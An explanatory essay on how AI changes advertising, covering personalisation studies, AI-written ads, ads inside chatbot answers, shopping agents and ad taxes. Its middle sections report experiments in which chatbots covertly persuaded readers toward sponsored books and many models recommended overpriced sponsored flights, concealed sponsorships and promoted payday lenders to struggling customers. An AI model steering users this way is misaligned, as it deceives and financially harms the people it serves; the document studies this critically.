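A platform can profit from its users' mistakes only if its ads change what they buy. Companies report that AI makes ads work much better, but such gains can come from three effects. AI can find people who are more likely to want the product, write an ad that works better on everyone, or tailor the ad to each person. Suppose a running-shoe shop switches from a staff-written ad to full AI personalisation, and purchases rise from 100 to 240 per 10,000 ads shown.

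| Ad | Audience | Purchases per 10,000 ads |
|---|---|---|
| Written by staff | Random adults | 100 |
| Written by AI, the same for everyone | Random adults | 110 |
| Written by AI for each person | Random adults | 115 |
| Written by AI for each person | People the platform picks | 240 |

Fitting the ad to each person accounts for only 5 of the 140 extra purchases. Picking the audience accounts for 125, but many of those buyers are runners who would have bought the shoes without an ad.

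Researchers would measure the effect of reaching the right people by showing the same ad to people the platform picks and to random people, while withholding it from some people in each group. They would measure the effect of better writing by showing two ads, neither of them personalised, to similar random groups.

The effect of fit is harder to isolate, because an ad that AI fits to one person is also written by AI. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* has a good design for isolating it. A language model wrote political arguments of about 200 words for readers with particular attributes. Participants read an argument written for someone like them, one written for someone with different attributes, or the model's best argument for a general audience. The general argument is an important comparison because an argument written for the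 wrong person may be less persuasive than a general one.

### Personality ads on Facebook

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how Alexander Nix, the head of Cambridge Analytica, promoted his company's supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological weaknesses before the 2016 American election. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested personality targeting on ordinary products in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook didn't let advertisers target personalities directly, so the researchers targeted people by the pages they had liked. Fans of "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverts, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts.

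In their largest experiment, the researchers ran ads for a British beauty retailer that reached 3.1 million women. They designed some ads for introverts and others for extraverts, and aimed each kind at both groups.

| Ad designed for | Audience | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per million women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 121 | 159 |
| Introverts | Extraverts | 791,270 | 90 | 114 |
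| Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 117 | 144 |
| Extraverts | Introverts | 762,218 | 62 | 81 |

Women who saw a matching ad were 54% more likely to buy, but no more likely to click. Both audiences saw both kinds of ad, so the difference in purchases can't simply be because one ad was better or one audience was keener to buy. In a second experiment, with a crossword app, matching ads led to 31% more installations, mainly among people who prefer the familiar to the new.

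Neither experiment included a general ad. Matching ads produced 151 purchases per million women, 54% more than the 98 from mismatched ads. But a good general ad might have produced 140, in which case the benefit of using personality data would be only 8%.

Facebook also didn't show the ads to random members of each audience. Eckles and colleagues pointed out that Facebook's software shows each ad to people it predicts will respond, so the women who saw one ad may have differed from those who saw another. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) describes this as a general problem with the tests that ad platforms offer.

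Suppose keen shoppers are five times as likely to buy as other people, whichever ad they see. If they make up 20% of ad A's viewers and 10% of ad B's, A will sell 29% more per viewer even though the two ads are equally persuasive. Delivery in the crossword experiment was uneven. Among people who prefer the familiar, the matching ad reached 18,210 and the other ad reached 8,926.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software could distort field studies, but thought it highly unlikely to explain their results. To do so, the software would have to favour the matching ad in both audiences. It could, because software that looks for people who will respond to an ad may find more of them in the audience the ad was designed for. Personality would then still matter, but the effect on an average woman would be smaller than the measured effect.

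### Does AI write better ads?

The largest test of AI-written ads is Meta's test of AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). The researchers first trained a model to predict which text would get more clicks, using past ads that had the same picture but different text. They then trained AdLlama to write text that the first model scored highly.

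In a ten-week trial in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either AdLlama or an earlier AI model, assigned at random. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The true gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

AdLlama wrote without data about individual viewers, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of better writing. But advertisers who had AdLlama also made 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave Meta's software more to choose from for each person, so some of the gain may come from better matching of ads to people. The researchers all work or used to work for Meta. They measured clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal.

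Evidence on AI-made pictures is mixed. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,633 ads on Taboola, which places ads on news sites. It compared ads with AI-made and human-made images that came from the same campaign and started on the same day. On average, the two kinds got similar numbers of clicks. Among ads meant to sell something, the share of clicks that led to a purchase or another desired action could have been from 5% lower to 46% higher with AI images. The ads ran in 2023 and used Stable Diffusion 2, which is now a very old image model.

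NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes more favourable results from a study by Lee, Todri and others. Ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads made by human experts, but using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant improvement. Perhaps the existing design left the AI too little freedom.

People also tend to prefer newer AI ads when researchers ask them to choose. In the second study in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 800 Americans each saw an AI-made ad and a human-made ad for a fictional phone, and 59.1% preferred the AI-made one. Its advantage was largest when the ads appealed to expert authority (63.0%) and disappeared when they stressed that time was running out (51.5%). But the study used only four pairs of ads, and one of the researchers had picked the AI ad in each pair from the output of several models. The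 result is therefore much weaker evidence about AI ads in general than about those four pairs.

AI has kept getting better at persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, on social and political issues. But skill at winning arguments may not help much with an ad that people scroll past in a second.

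### Does it help to know who is reading?

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalised ones. They ran seven small studies with a total of 1,788 people. Larger experiments since then suggest that the benefit is often small.

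In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Some models received information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others had also learned from earlier participants' age, gender and politics. The table compares the effect of this personalisation with the effects of other ways to make the AI more persuasive.

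| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the replies that another model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

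The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal information added about a twentieth. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

By contrast, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a clear benefit from personalisation. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

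When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having personal information raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% compared with not having it. Human debaters did no better when they had the same facts. The benefit was also less certain on topics people held strong opinions about.

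The two experiments may be less contradictory than they look. In a long conversation, people reveal a lot about themselves, so even a model that starts with no information can adapt its arguments to them. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage of the debate, which made it more important to pick the right argument at once. Their study was also much smaller, with about 150 debates of each kind, so its estimate is far less precise. I would put more weight on the larger experiment for long conversations, but ads are typically short, so Salvi and colleagues' result may still be relevant.

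### From politics to products

Personal details may matter more when someone is shopping. A good argument for school uniforms is much the same for everyone, but which printer cartridge someone needs depends on their printer.

A field experiment in India supports this. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) describes how Kapoor and Kumar sent WhatsApp ads to 21,328 customers of a shop selling eco-friendly products. One group received AI-made videos in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted them by name and mentioned products suited to their past purchases. Everyone in a second group received the same general video, and a third group received personalised pictures with text.

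The personalised videos got 65 more clicks per 1,000 customers than the general video, and 94 more than the personalised pictures. The general video beat the personalised pictures by about 29 clicks, so the format mattered as well as the personalisation. Because the researchers assigned customers to groups at random and sent the ads directly, a platform's software couldn't distort the comparison. But each customer received only one ad. Customers may click on a video that greets them by name because it is new, and may ignore such videos once they have seen several.

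Kapoor and Kumar also estimate that 10,000 personalised videos would cost about $13 each with AI, compared with $120 each if a celebrity recorded them. For 100,000 videos, the cost with AI would fall to $2.20 each.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used language models to write Facebook and Instagram ads for a newspaper article, adapting the text for men, women, young adults or older adults. Overall, people were no more likely to like, share, comment on or save the personalised ads than a general one. Older adults responded less when the ad imitated the way older people supposedly talk, with 14% reacting to it compared with 19% for the general ad.

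This personalisation was much cruder than in India, since an ad written for "women" has to suit half of all adults. The test was also small, with only about 600 people in each group seeing each version, so a difference of 4 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance. It would probably have missed a gain as small as AdLlama's. El Fraihi and colleagues also acknowledge that Meta's software still influenced who saw each ad.

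They also asked 800 people which ads they liked. Men, women and young adults preferred the general ad, yet it did no better in the live test. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure stated preferences, including those by Meguellati and colleagues. In the first of those, a phone ad written for people who were very open to new experiences appealed more to them than to other people, but the same might have been true of any ad for a new phone.

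The text of the ads also affected who saw them. When El Fraihi and colleagues let Meta choose the audience, 63% of the people who saw an ad with no text were men. Adding text written in a style meant for women cut this to 54%. Text written for older adults instead reduced their share of the audience, from 14% to 8%. If more women respond to an ad tailored to them, the reason may therefore be only that more women saw it.

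### When people notice the AI

Some people dislike ads that they think AI has made. Exner and colleagues asked people to rate how artificial the images in their study looked. Among images that looked entirely human-made, those made by AI got about a third more clicks, but this advantage disappeared as the images looked more artificial. Advertisers therefore have a reason to use AI and to hide that they use it. Large faces made images seem human-made, while strong colours made them seem artificial.

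Telling people directly that AI made an ad has a larger effect. In the study by Lee, Todri and others, disclosure cut clicks by 31.5%, which would more than cancel a 19% gain. Meguellati and colleagues found that people who correctly identified the AI-made ad were 21.2 percentage points less likely to have chosen it. But participants chose an ad before guessing which one was AI-made, so some may have blamed AI for an ad they already disliked.

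However, people don't always resist AI. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they were debating a human. People may find it less embarrassing to lose an argument to a machine, or good arguments may have made them suspect that their opponent was an AI.

Knowing that an ad is targeted may protect people less than knowing that AI is involved. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) used pop-ups to warn people about political ads matched to their personalities, but the matched ads were still more persuasive.

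### Small effects on billions of ads

Suppose 1% of the people who see an ad buy the product, and AI raises that rate to 1.1%. No user would notice one extra purchase per 1,000 ads, but over ten billion ads it adds up to ten million purchases. An experiment would need over 150,000 people in each group to detect an effect this small reliably.

The ten million extra purchases could be good or bad for buyers, depending on how many they regret. Some buyers would otherwise have bought a similar product elsewhere, and for them only the difference between the two products matters.

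A small increase in persuasion may also do little harm to each buyer. If a lamp costs $40 and a new ad makes everyone think it is worth $2 more, the extra buyers are people who previously valued it at between $38 and $40. They gain $1 on average if what the ad told them is true, and lose $1 on average if it is exaggerated. Across ten million such buyers, the loss would total $10 million.

The loss is much larger if people already overvalued the lamp. Suppose they overestimated its value by $10 before the new ad exaggerated it by another $2. The extra buyers would then lose $11 on average, so the ad would do eleven times as much harm even though it is no more persuasive.

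Training AI to persuade may also make it less accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive, because telling a model to invent information didn't help. They were probably a by-product of making more claims. AdLlama's training rewarded clicks and penalised only writing too much or straying too far from the earlier model, not inaccuracy. Advertisers had to approve its text before using it, and may have caught some exaggerations.

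### Fading effects and rival ads

Persuasion often fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later. This limits the influence of an ad for something people will buy much later, such as a car, but an ad for a chocolate bar only has to work for a minute. Fading also adds to regret when a commitment outlasts the buyer's enthusiasm. Someone who signs a two-year phone contract after seeing a persuasive ad may lose interest within a month and still owe 23 payments.

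Rival ads can also cancel each other out, as in the example of two firms that both pay for campaigns. Experiments rarely capture this because they usually improve one side's message while most of its rivals' messages stay the same. AdLlama's 6.7% is therefore closer to the gain from getting a better tool before competitors do than to the effect if every advertiser had it.

Rivals' ads only partly cancel out when they also attract new customers. Two lenders may take borrowers from each other, but their ads can also persuade more people to borrow. Political campaigns usually face opponents who argue the other side, but few companies pay for ads telling people to keep the phone they already have.

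## What happens when the ad is part of a chatbot's answer?

A conversational ad is a paid promotion beside or inside an AI chatbot's answers. Someone who asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy has told it what they want and will probably take the reply as advice. So far, companies have mostly put ads beside the answers, where people can ignore them. Experiments suggest that ads inside the answers would influence people far more.

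### Ads beside the answer

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there by October, and the expansion brought the number of countries with ads to 89. The ads appear for some people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on more expensive plans (Qiu and Mei, 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*).

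Suppose Maria asks ChatGPT for help planning a vegetable garden and then mentions that she has only a balcony. A language model infers from the conversation what she might want, and an auction picks the ad (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). The auction favours ads that are relevant to the conversation, and personalised ads can also draw on Maria's past chats. A labelled ad for balcony planters then appears below the answer. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it tries to keep ads out of sensitive conversations (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

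Other companies have made different choices. The table relies mainly on Qiu and Mei's comparison from May 2026.

| Assistant | Paid promotion in the assistant | How ads use data or existing campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer | The conversation, and sometimes past chats |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line on how they relate to it | The whole conversation in that session |
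| Google AI Overviews (summaries in search results) | Ads above, below and in some countries within the summary | Google's existing ad campaigns and auctions |
| Google AI Mode (a chatbot version of search) | Labelled listings alongside the answer | Can include connected Gmail, Photos and Drive |
| Meta AI | None disclosed | Chats can shape ads on Meta's other apps |
| Perplexity | None in its related products | – |
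| Claude | None | – |

In October 2026 Google announced ads in AI Mode in ten more countries, including India and Australia, and ads on follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). It planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom by the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). Google is also preparing to put ads in its Gemini app, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026).

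A change to Google's privacy policy, which Osmundson (2026) covers in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, lets Google use Gmail to shape ads in AI Mode. This could create another data externality, because a user who chooses to connect her inbox also shares messages from people who had no say in that choice.

Both companies have strong reasons to sell more of these ads. Google's search revenue growth has slowed for two quarters in a row, partly because AI Mode earns less from ads, according to Southern's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026). ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By early December the rate was $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*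 (2026), but that was after the Cyber Monday sales and may not last.

Ad revenue of $3 billion a year is $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Facebook earned $3.18 per user per month in 2022, or about $38 a year, so OpenAI would need about 15 times as much ad revenue to match it. OpenAI could show more ads or make each one more effective, and putting them inside the answers might be a way to do that.

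The ads may also help people find things they want. OpenAI cites a test in which new customers made 67% of the extra purchases that its ads brought to Dose, a wellness brand. Unlike a count of clicks, this figure leaves out people who would have bought anyway, but it doesn't show whether the new customers were glad they bought.

### How promotion can enter an answer

Qiu and Mei distinguish four ways a company could use a chatbot's answers to sell things. If a man asks why he sleeps badly, the chatbot could name a particular brand of mattress. It could talk mostly about mattresses, without naming a brand, and hardly mention stress or coffee. It could take him to a shop's checkout page when he might have gone to a doctor. Over many months, it could teach him to treat every problem as something to shop for.

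They define commercial influence as the difference that the intervention makes to what the chatbot recommends or the user selects:

*influence = probability of the product with the intervention − probability without it*

If a chatbot would recommend a certain mattress to 5% of people who sleep badly, and recommends it to 20% after the maker pays, the payment's influence is 15 percentage points. The company that runs the chatbot could measure this by switching the promotion off for some users, but a user can't measure it because he sees only one answer. A label can tell him that a brand has paid for a mention. It is harder to label an omission, such as an answer about poor sleep that leaves out advice to drink less coffee.

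Computer scientists have designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the text as a model generates it. Qiu and Mei found no company that had publicly documented using one as of May 2026. They also point out that some influence of this kind can help people, who often want relevant products and can't read every review.

### An experiment with 2,012 readers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on promotion inside answers. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", but didn't tell most participants.

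One group used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The chatbot searched the catalogue and showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored.

For one chatbot group, the sponsored book came first but the chatbot described every book neutrally. For another, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to pick the sponsored book. A third group had the same persuasive chatbot, but got a warning that it would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

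Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The last column below is calculated from the change they reported.

| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the researchers revealed the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33% | 32% |
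| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30% | 27% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 38% | 32% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 39% | 34% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38% | 33% |

People picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. The share who chose one differed by only 4.4 percentage points between the search page and a neutral chatbot, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The result was similar for all five models.

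The companies say they don't let advertisers influence the chatbot's answer. If that is true, today's labelled ads are closer to the neutral chatbot than to the persuasive one, and this experiment gives little reason to think ChatGPT's current ads steer people much more than search ads do.

### How the chatbots persuaded people

The chatbots praised the sponsored books and criticised the others. They used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they were much more likely to add warnings to the rest. False claims were rare and only about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

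People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot discouraged them from the others. Two tactics stood out: adding caveats to the other books and describing them perfunctorily. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so they may not have caused the difference. The chatbot might use more caveats with people who seem easy to put off. But if discouragement does work this well, checking the ad for false claims would miss the main problem, which is what the chatbot says about the alternatives.

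The chatbots also personalised their pitches, for example by telling a reader how a book matched her tastes. They did this 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. But no group had a chatbot that persuaded without personalising, so we can't tell how much of the jump to 61.2% came from personalisation.

The jump is much larger than the 9.4 points by which AI conversations shifted people's political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Someone who wants a good thriller may have no preference among five she has never heard of, whereas most people already have a view on immigration.

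### Labels and detection

People chose the sponsored option 55.5% of the time with the warning and labels, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. They may help somewhat, but most people still followed the chatbot's advice.

Only 40% of people in the labelled group reported any bias. Some of the rest may have missed the labels, though most probably didn't, given the warning. Others may have seen the labels without thinking that the chatbot's advice was biased. A person who reads "Sponsored" beside a book learns that someone paid to promote it, but not that the chatbot's lukewarm comments about the other four books are part of the promotion.

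When the chatbot hid its intentions, 14.6% of people reported bias, slightly more than the 11.7% who did so after using the search page. To hide them, the chatbot had to tone down its praise, and sponsored choices fell to 40.7%. A company could still accept fewer sponsored choices if customers who notice the promotion are likely to leave.

### Were the readers worse off?

About a third of people in every group kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the small differences between groups could be due to chance. Readers who had been persuaded to choose a book seemed to value it about as much as readers who had found one by searching.

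Learning about the sponsorship made some participants change their minds. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with 1 point in the search group. The fall was just as large among people who had already seen the labels, so they seem to have learned something new when the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing.

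The study's design made large losses unlikely, so this result is not good evidence that persuasion does little harm. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random from those that matched each request, so a sponsored book was on average as suitable as any other match. Nobody paid for the book either. In a real market, the sponsor might be a good new publisher or a company that can afford to advertise because it overcharges.

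Suppose persuasion moves 39 out of every 100 shoppers to a sponsored product, as it did here. If that product is as good a deal as the one they would have chosen, they lose nothing, although rival sellers lose customers. If it leaves each of them $5 worse off, the total loss is $195 per 100 shoppers. The experiment provides a good estimate of how many shoppers switch, but almost no evidence of how much, if anything, each of them loses.

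The choice between a book and $1 also can't distinguish a reader who values her book at $1.50 from one who values it at $7. Most participants preferred the dollar, which suggests that they didn't care much which book they got and had little reason to resist persuasion. People choosing a laptop or a pension would probably be more careful, and they could look up the alternatives, which participants had agreed not to do. Someone whom an assistant has helped for a year might trust it more, or she might have learned to ignore its shopping tips.

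### Whose side do the models take?

Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbots in their experiment to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company only encourages them to favour its sponsors. They had 23 models act as a travel assistant and asked them to prioritise certain airlines. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

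Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows results for five of the stronger models on this test and two others. In one, the customer asked for a particular airline, and the researchers recorded how often models that mentioned a sponsored alternative did not disclose the sponsorship. In the other, a customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model was instructed to promote a payday lender if this was necessary for the customer's benefit.

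| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't mention the sponsorship | Promoted the payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

No model in the table did well on everything. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight and almost never suggested the lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok disclosed sponsorships the most, but it also promoted sponsors the most. A company that wants to put ads in its assistant therefore can't rely on another company's good results.

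The models also treated rich and poor customers differently. They recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off, judging by details such as their job, and to 49% of those who seemed poor. Wu and colleagues studied this further by telling the models how much money the customer had and how much commission the company would earn. They summarised each model's behaviour with a formula that can be written like this:

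*log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission*

Here α is the model's general leaning towards sponsors, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's. An extra $300 is 30% of the wealth of a customer with $1,000, but only 0.15% for one with $200,000. So a model with a high β will recommend the cheaper flight to the poorer customer and the expensive one to the richer customer. Most models' recommendations changed with the customer's wealth, but they changed less consistently with the commission.

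This is a kind of AI personalisation that needs no advertising data, because the model guesses from the conversation who can afford to pay more. In the test where the customer had already chosen an airline, some models brought up the sponsored alternative more often to poorer customers, which may seem less fair than charging the rich more. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, mentioned it to 53% of poorer customers and 31% of richer ones when it reasoned before answering.

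Instructions to put the customer first made many models more helpful. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions, usually recommending the sponsored flight more often whichever side they were told to favour. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave better. The tests also used invented customers and simple instructions, so they show how models respond to a conflict of interest, not how ChatGPT's or Google's actual ads work.

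### Personalised ads in ordinary conversations

People use chatbots for much more than shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked advertised products into everyday answers. It guessed each user's interests, personality and background from what they typed, then picked a product related to the topic. If someone asked for a cover letter, the reply might recommend an online course.

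The researchers recruited 179 people and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some used a chatbot with no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. The researchers split each group between GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5.

Most people who got ads noticed that the chatbot mentioned brands, but many didn't realise these were ads. One person said the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link never noticed it. Only a few clicked it, and more people tried to turn off the ads by asking the chatbot to stop. This suggests that a chatbot should at least be able to answer questions about its own ads.

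Participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than the version with no ads. Labels made the chatbot seem less trustworthy. Once participants knew about the advertising, many called it manipulative or intrusive. The ratings are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. Since every ad was personalised, the study can't show whether personalisation made the ads more effective or harder to spot.

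If these results hold more widely, a company that labels its ads clearly will look worse than one that hides them, at least until users find out. Users may then also lose trust in assistants that never carried ads, in which case the company that hid its ads would have harmed its competitors as well as its users.

### Agents that spend the user's money

A chatbot that recommends a book leaves the choice to the reader, but personal agents can buy things themselves. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta offers a rival agent called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in six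 weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

When an agent shops for a user, she may never see the alternatives. Suppose it makes 100 purchases a year for her and overpays by $2 each time because it favours certain sellers. She loses $200, almost as much as a year's subscription, though no single purchase looks suspicious. Her satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, since she might be happy with every item.

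This can happen even if the agent takes no money from sellers. Qiu and Mei describe research by Allouah and others showing that a product's position on the page and the platform's endorsements influence shopping agents. Sellers can gain market share by rewriting their product descriptions to suit the agent. Advertising of this kind would harm people who never see an ad, because it targets the software that shops for them.

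Amit Zac and Michal Gal have examined whether AI shopping advice favours established brands. It might, partly because a language model has learned from far more text about a famous brand of trainers than about a firm that started last year. If so, small firms would find it harder to reach the customers they now get through targeted ads, though paid placement in a chatbot could help.

### When nobody is there to see the ad

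Agents also affect the websites they visit. Suppose a man sends an agent to read ten recipe sites and summarise them. He saves time, but the sites' advertisers gain nothing, because no person saw the ads. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, models what happens when advertisers can't tell which visits are human. The title refers to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car, or "lemon", offer less for every car.

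If a human view is worth *v* to an advertiser and a share *a* of visits comes from agents, advertisers will pay only *v*(1 − *a*) per view. If *v* is 2 cents and half of visits come from agents, the price is 1 cent. Each person who sends an agent therefore costs the websites 2 cents, and has no reason to consider that loss.

Suppose each use of an agent saves the user 5 cents' worth of effort, earns the AI company half a cent and costs websites 2 cents. Using an agent also causes people between 0 and 10 cents' worth of trouble or worry, with every amount equally likely. Half of them will use one, but society gains only when the trouble or worry is below 3.5 cents, which is true for 35% of people. The other 15% who use agents do so even though the total loss is larger than the gain. In Hasan's model, enough use of agents can make the ad-funded market collapse.

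The conclusion depends on what human attention to ads is worth to society. The model counts every cent of ad revenue as a benefit to society. If each human view also did 1.5 cents of harm that the viewer didn't foresee, for example by leading to regretted purchases, half would be the right share of people to use agents after all. Losing a news site whose ads mostly inform people would be a real loss, but losing a site that depends on ads for worthless supplements would not.

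The model also assumes that agents are worth nothing to advertisers. This fits an agent that summarises recipes, but one with permission to buy a frying pan may be worth more to a seller than most human visitors. If websites learn to identify agents, they can also charge them for access and keep the price of human attention from falling.

### Could an assistant protect people from ads?

An assistant that works only for its user could reduce many of the harms in earlier models. It doesn't get annoyed by ads or buy on impulse. It can compare sellers, which would lower prices in Bergemann and Bonatti's model. It can also read reviews from long-term owners, which would sooner reveal the faults of a product that looks good at first.

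In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that wasn't told to persuade described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same way. Many of the models in Wu and colleagues' study also treated customers more fairly when told to put them first. Models like these could probably serve as decent shopping advisers if their owners wanted them to.

Their owners may not want them to, because the companies best placed to offer such assistants include Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertisers, and OpenAI, which has started to earn some from them. Competition gives these companies some reason to be honest, and a company such as Anthropic can advertise that Claude has no ads. But people will only leave because of bad advice if they notice it, and most people in the book experiment didn't.

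Charging users helps, because a company that depends on subscriptions has more to lose if customers stop trusting its assistant, but the company still has an incentive to take commissions as well. Charging could also leave people who can't afford a subscription with assistants from the companies that have the strongest incentives to steer them. OpenAI argues that ads pay for a free version that many of these people would otherwise go without. For someone who uses it mostly to revise for exams or translate letters, that access may well be worth a few biased shopping recommendations.

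## Which remedies would reduce the harm, and at what cost?

Each remedy works better against some harms than others, and each could hurt someone. For example, identity checks on advertisers do nothing about a feed crowded with honest ads, and a tax on ads does little for a pensioner who has sent her savings to a scammer.

| Remedy | Harm it suits best | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on ad revenue | Too many ads, feeds built to hold attention | Advertisers, shoppers, people who can't afford subscriptions |
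| Limits on data and targeting | Leaked data, ads that exploit sensitive traits | Small advertisers, people who like relevant ads |
| Explanations and labels | Misplaced trust | Advertisers that do little tracking |
| Liability and identity checks | Fraud | New and very small advertisers |

### Taxes that companies are supposed to avoid

The two best-known proposals for ad taxes are designed to make companies change their business so that they no longer owe the tax, rather than to raise money. In 2021 the economist Paul Romer proposed an American tax on digital ad revenue, with rates that rise with a company's size. A company would pay nothing on its first $5 billion a year, 5% on the next slice and over 70% on anything above $60 billion. He hopes the largest firms will respond by selling subscriptions or splitting up, because he sees their knowledge of citizens as a threat to democracy.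 He would tax revenue rather than profit because multinationals can shift profits to low-tax countries.

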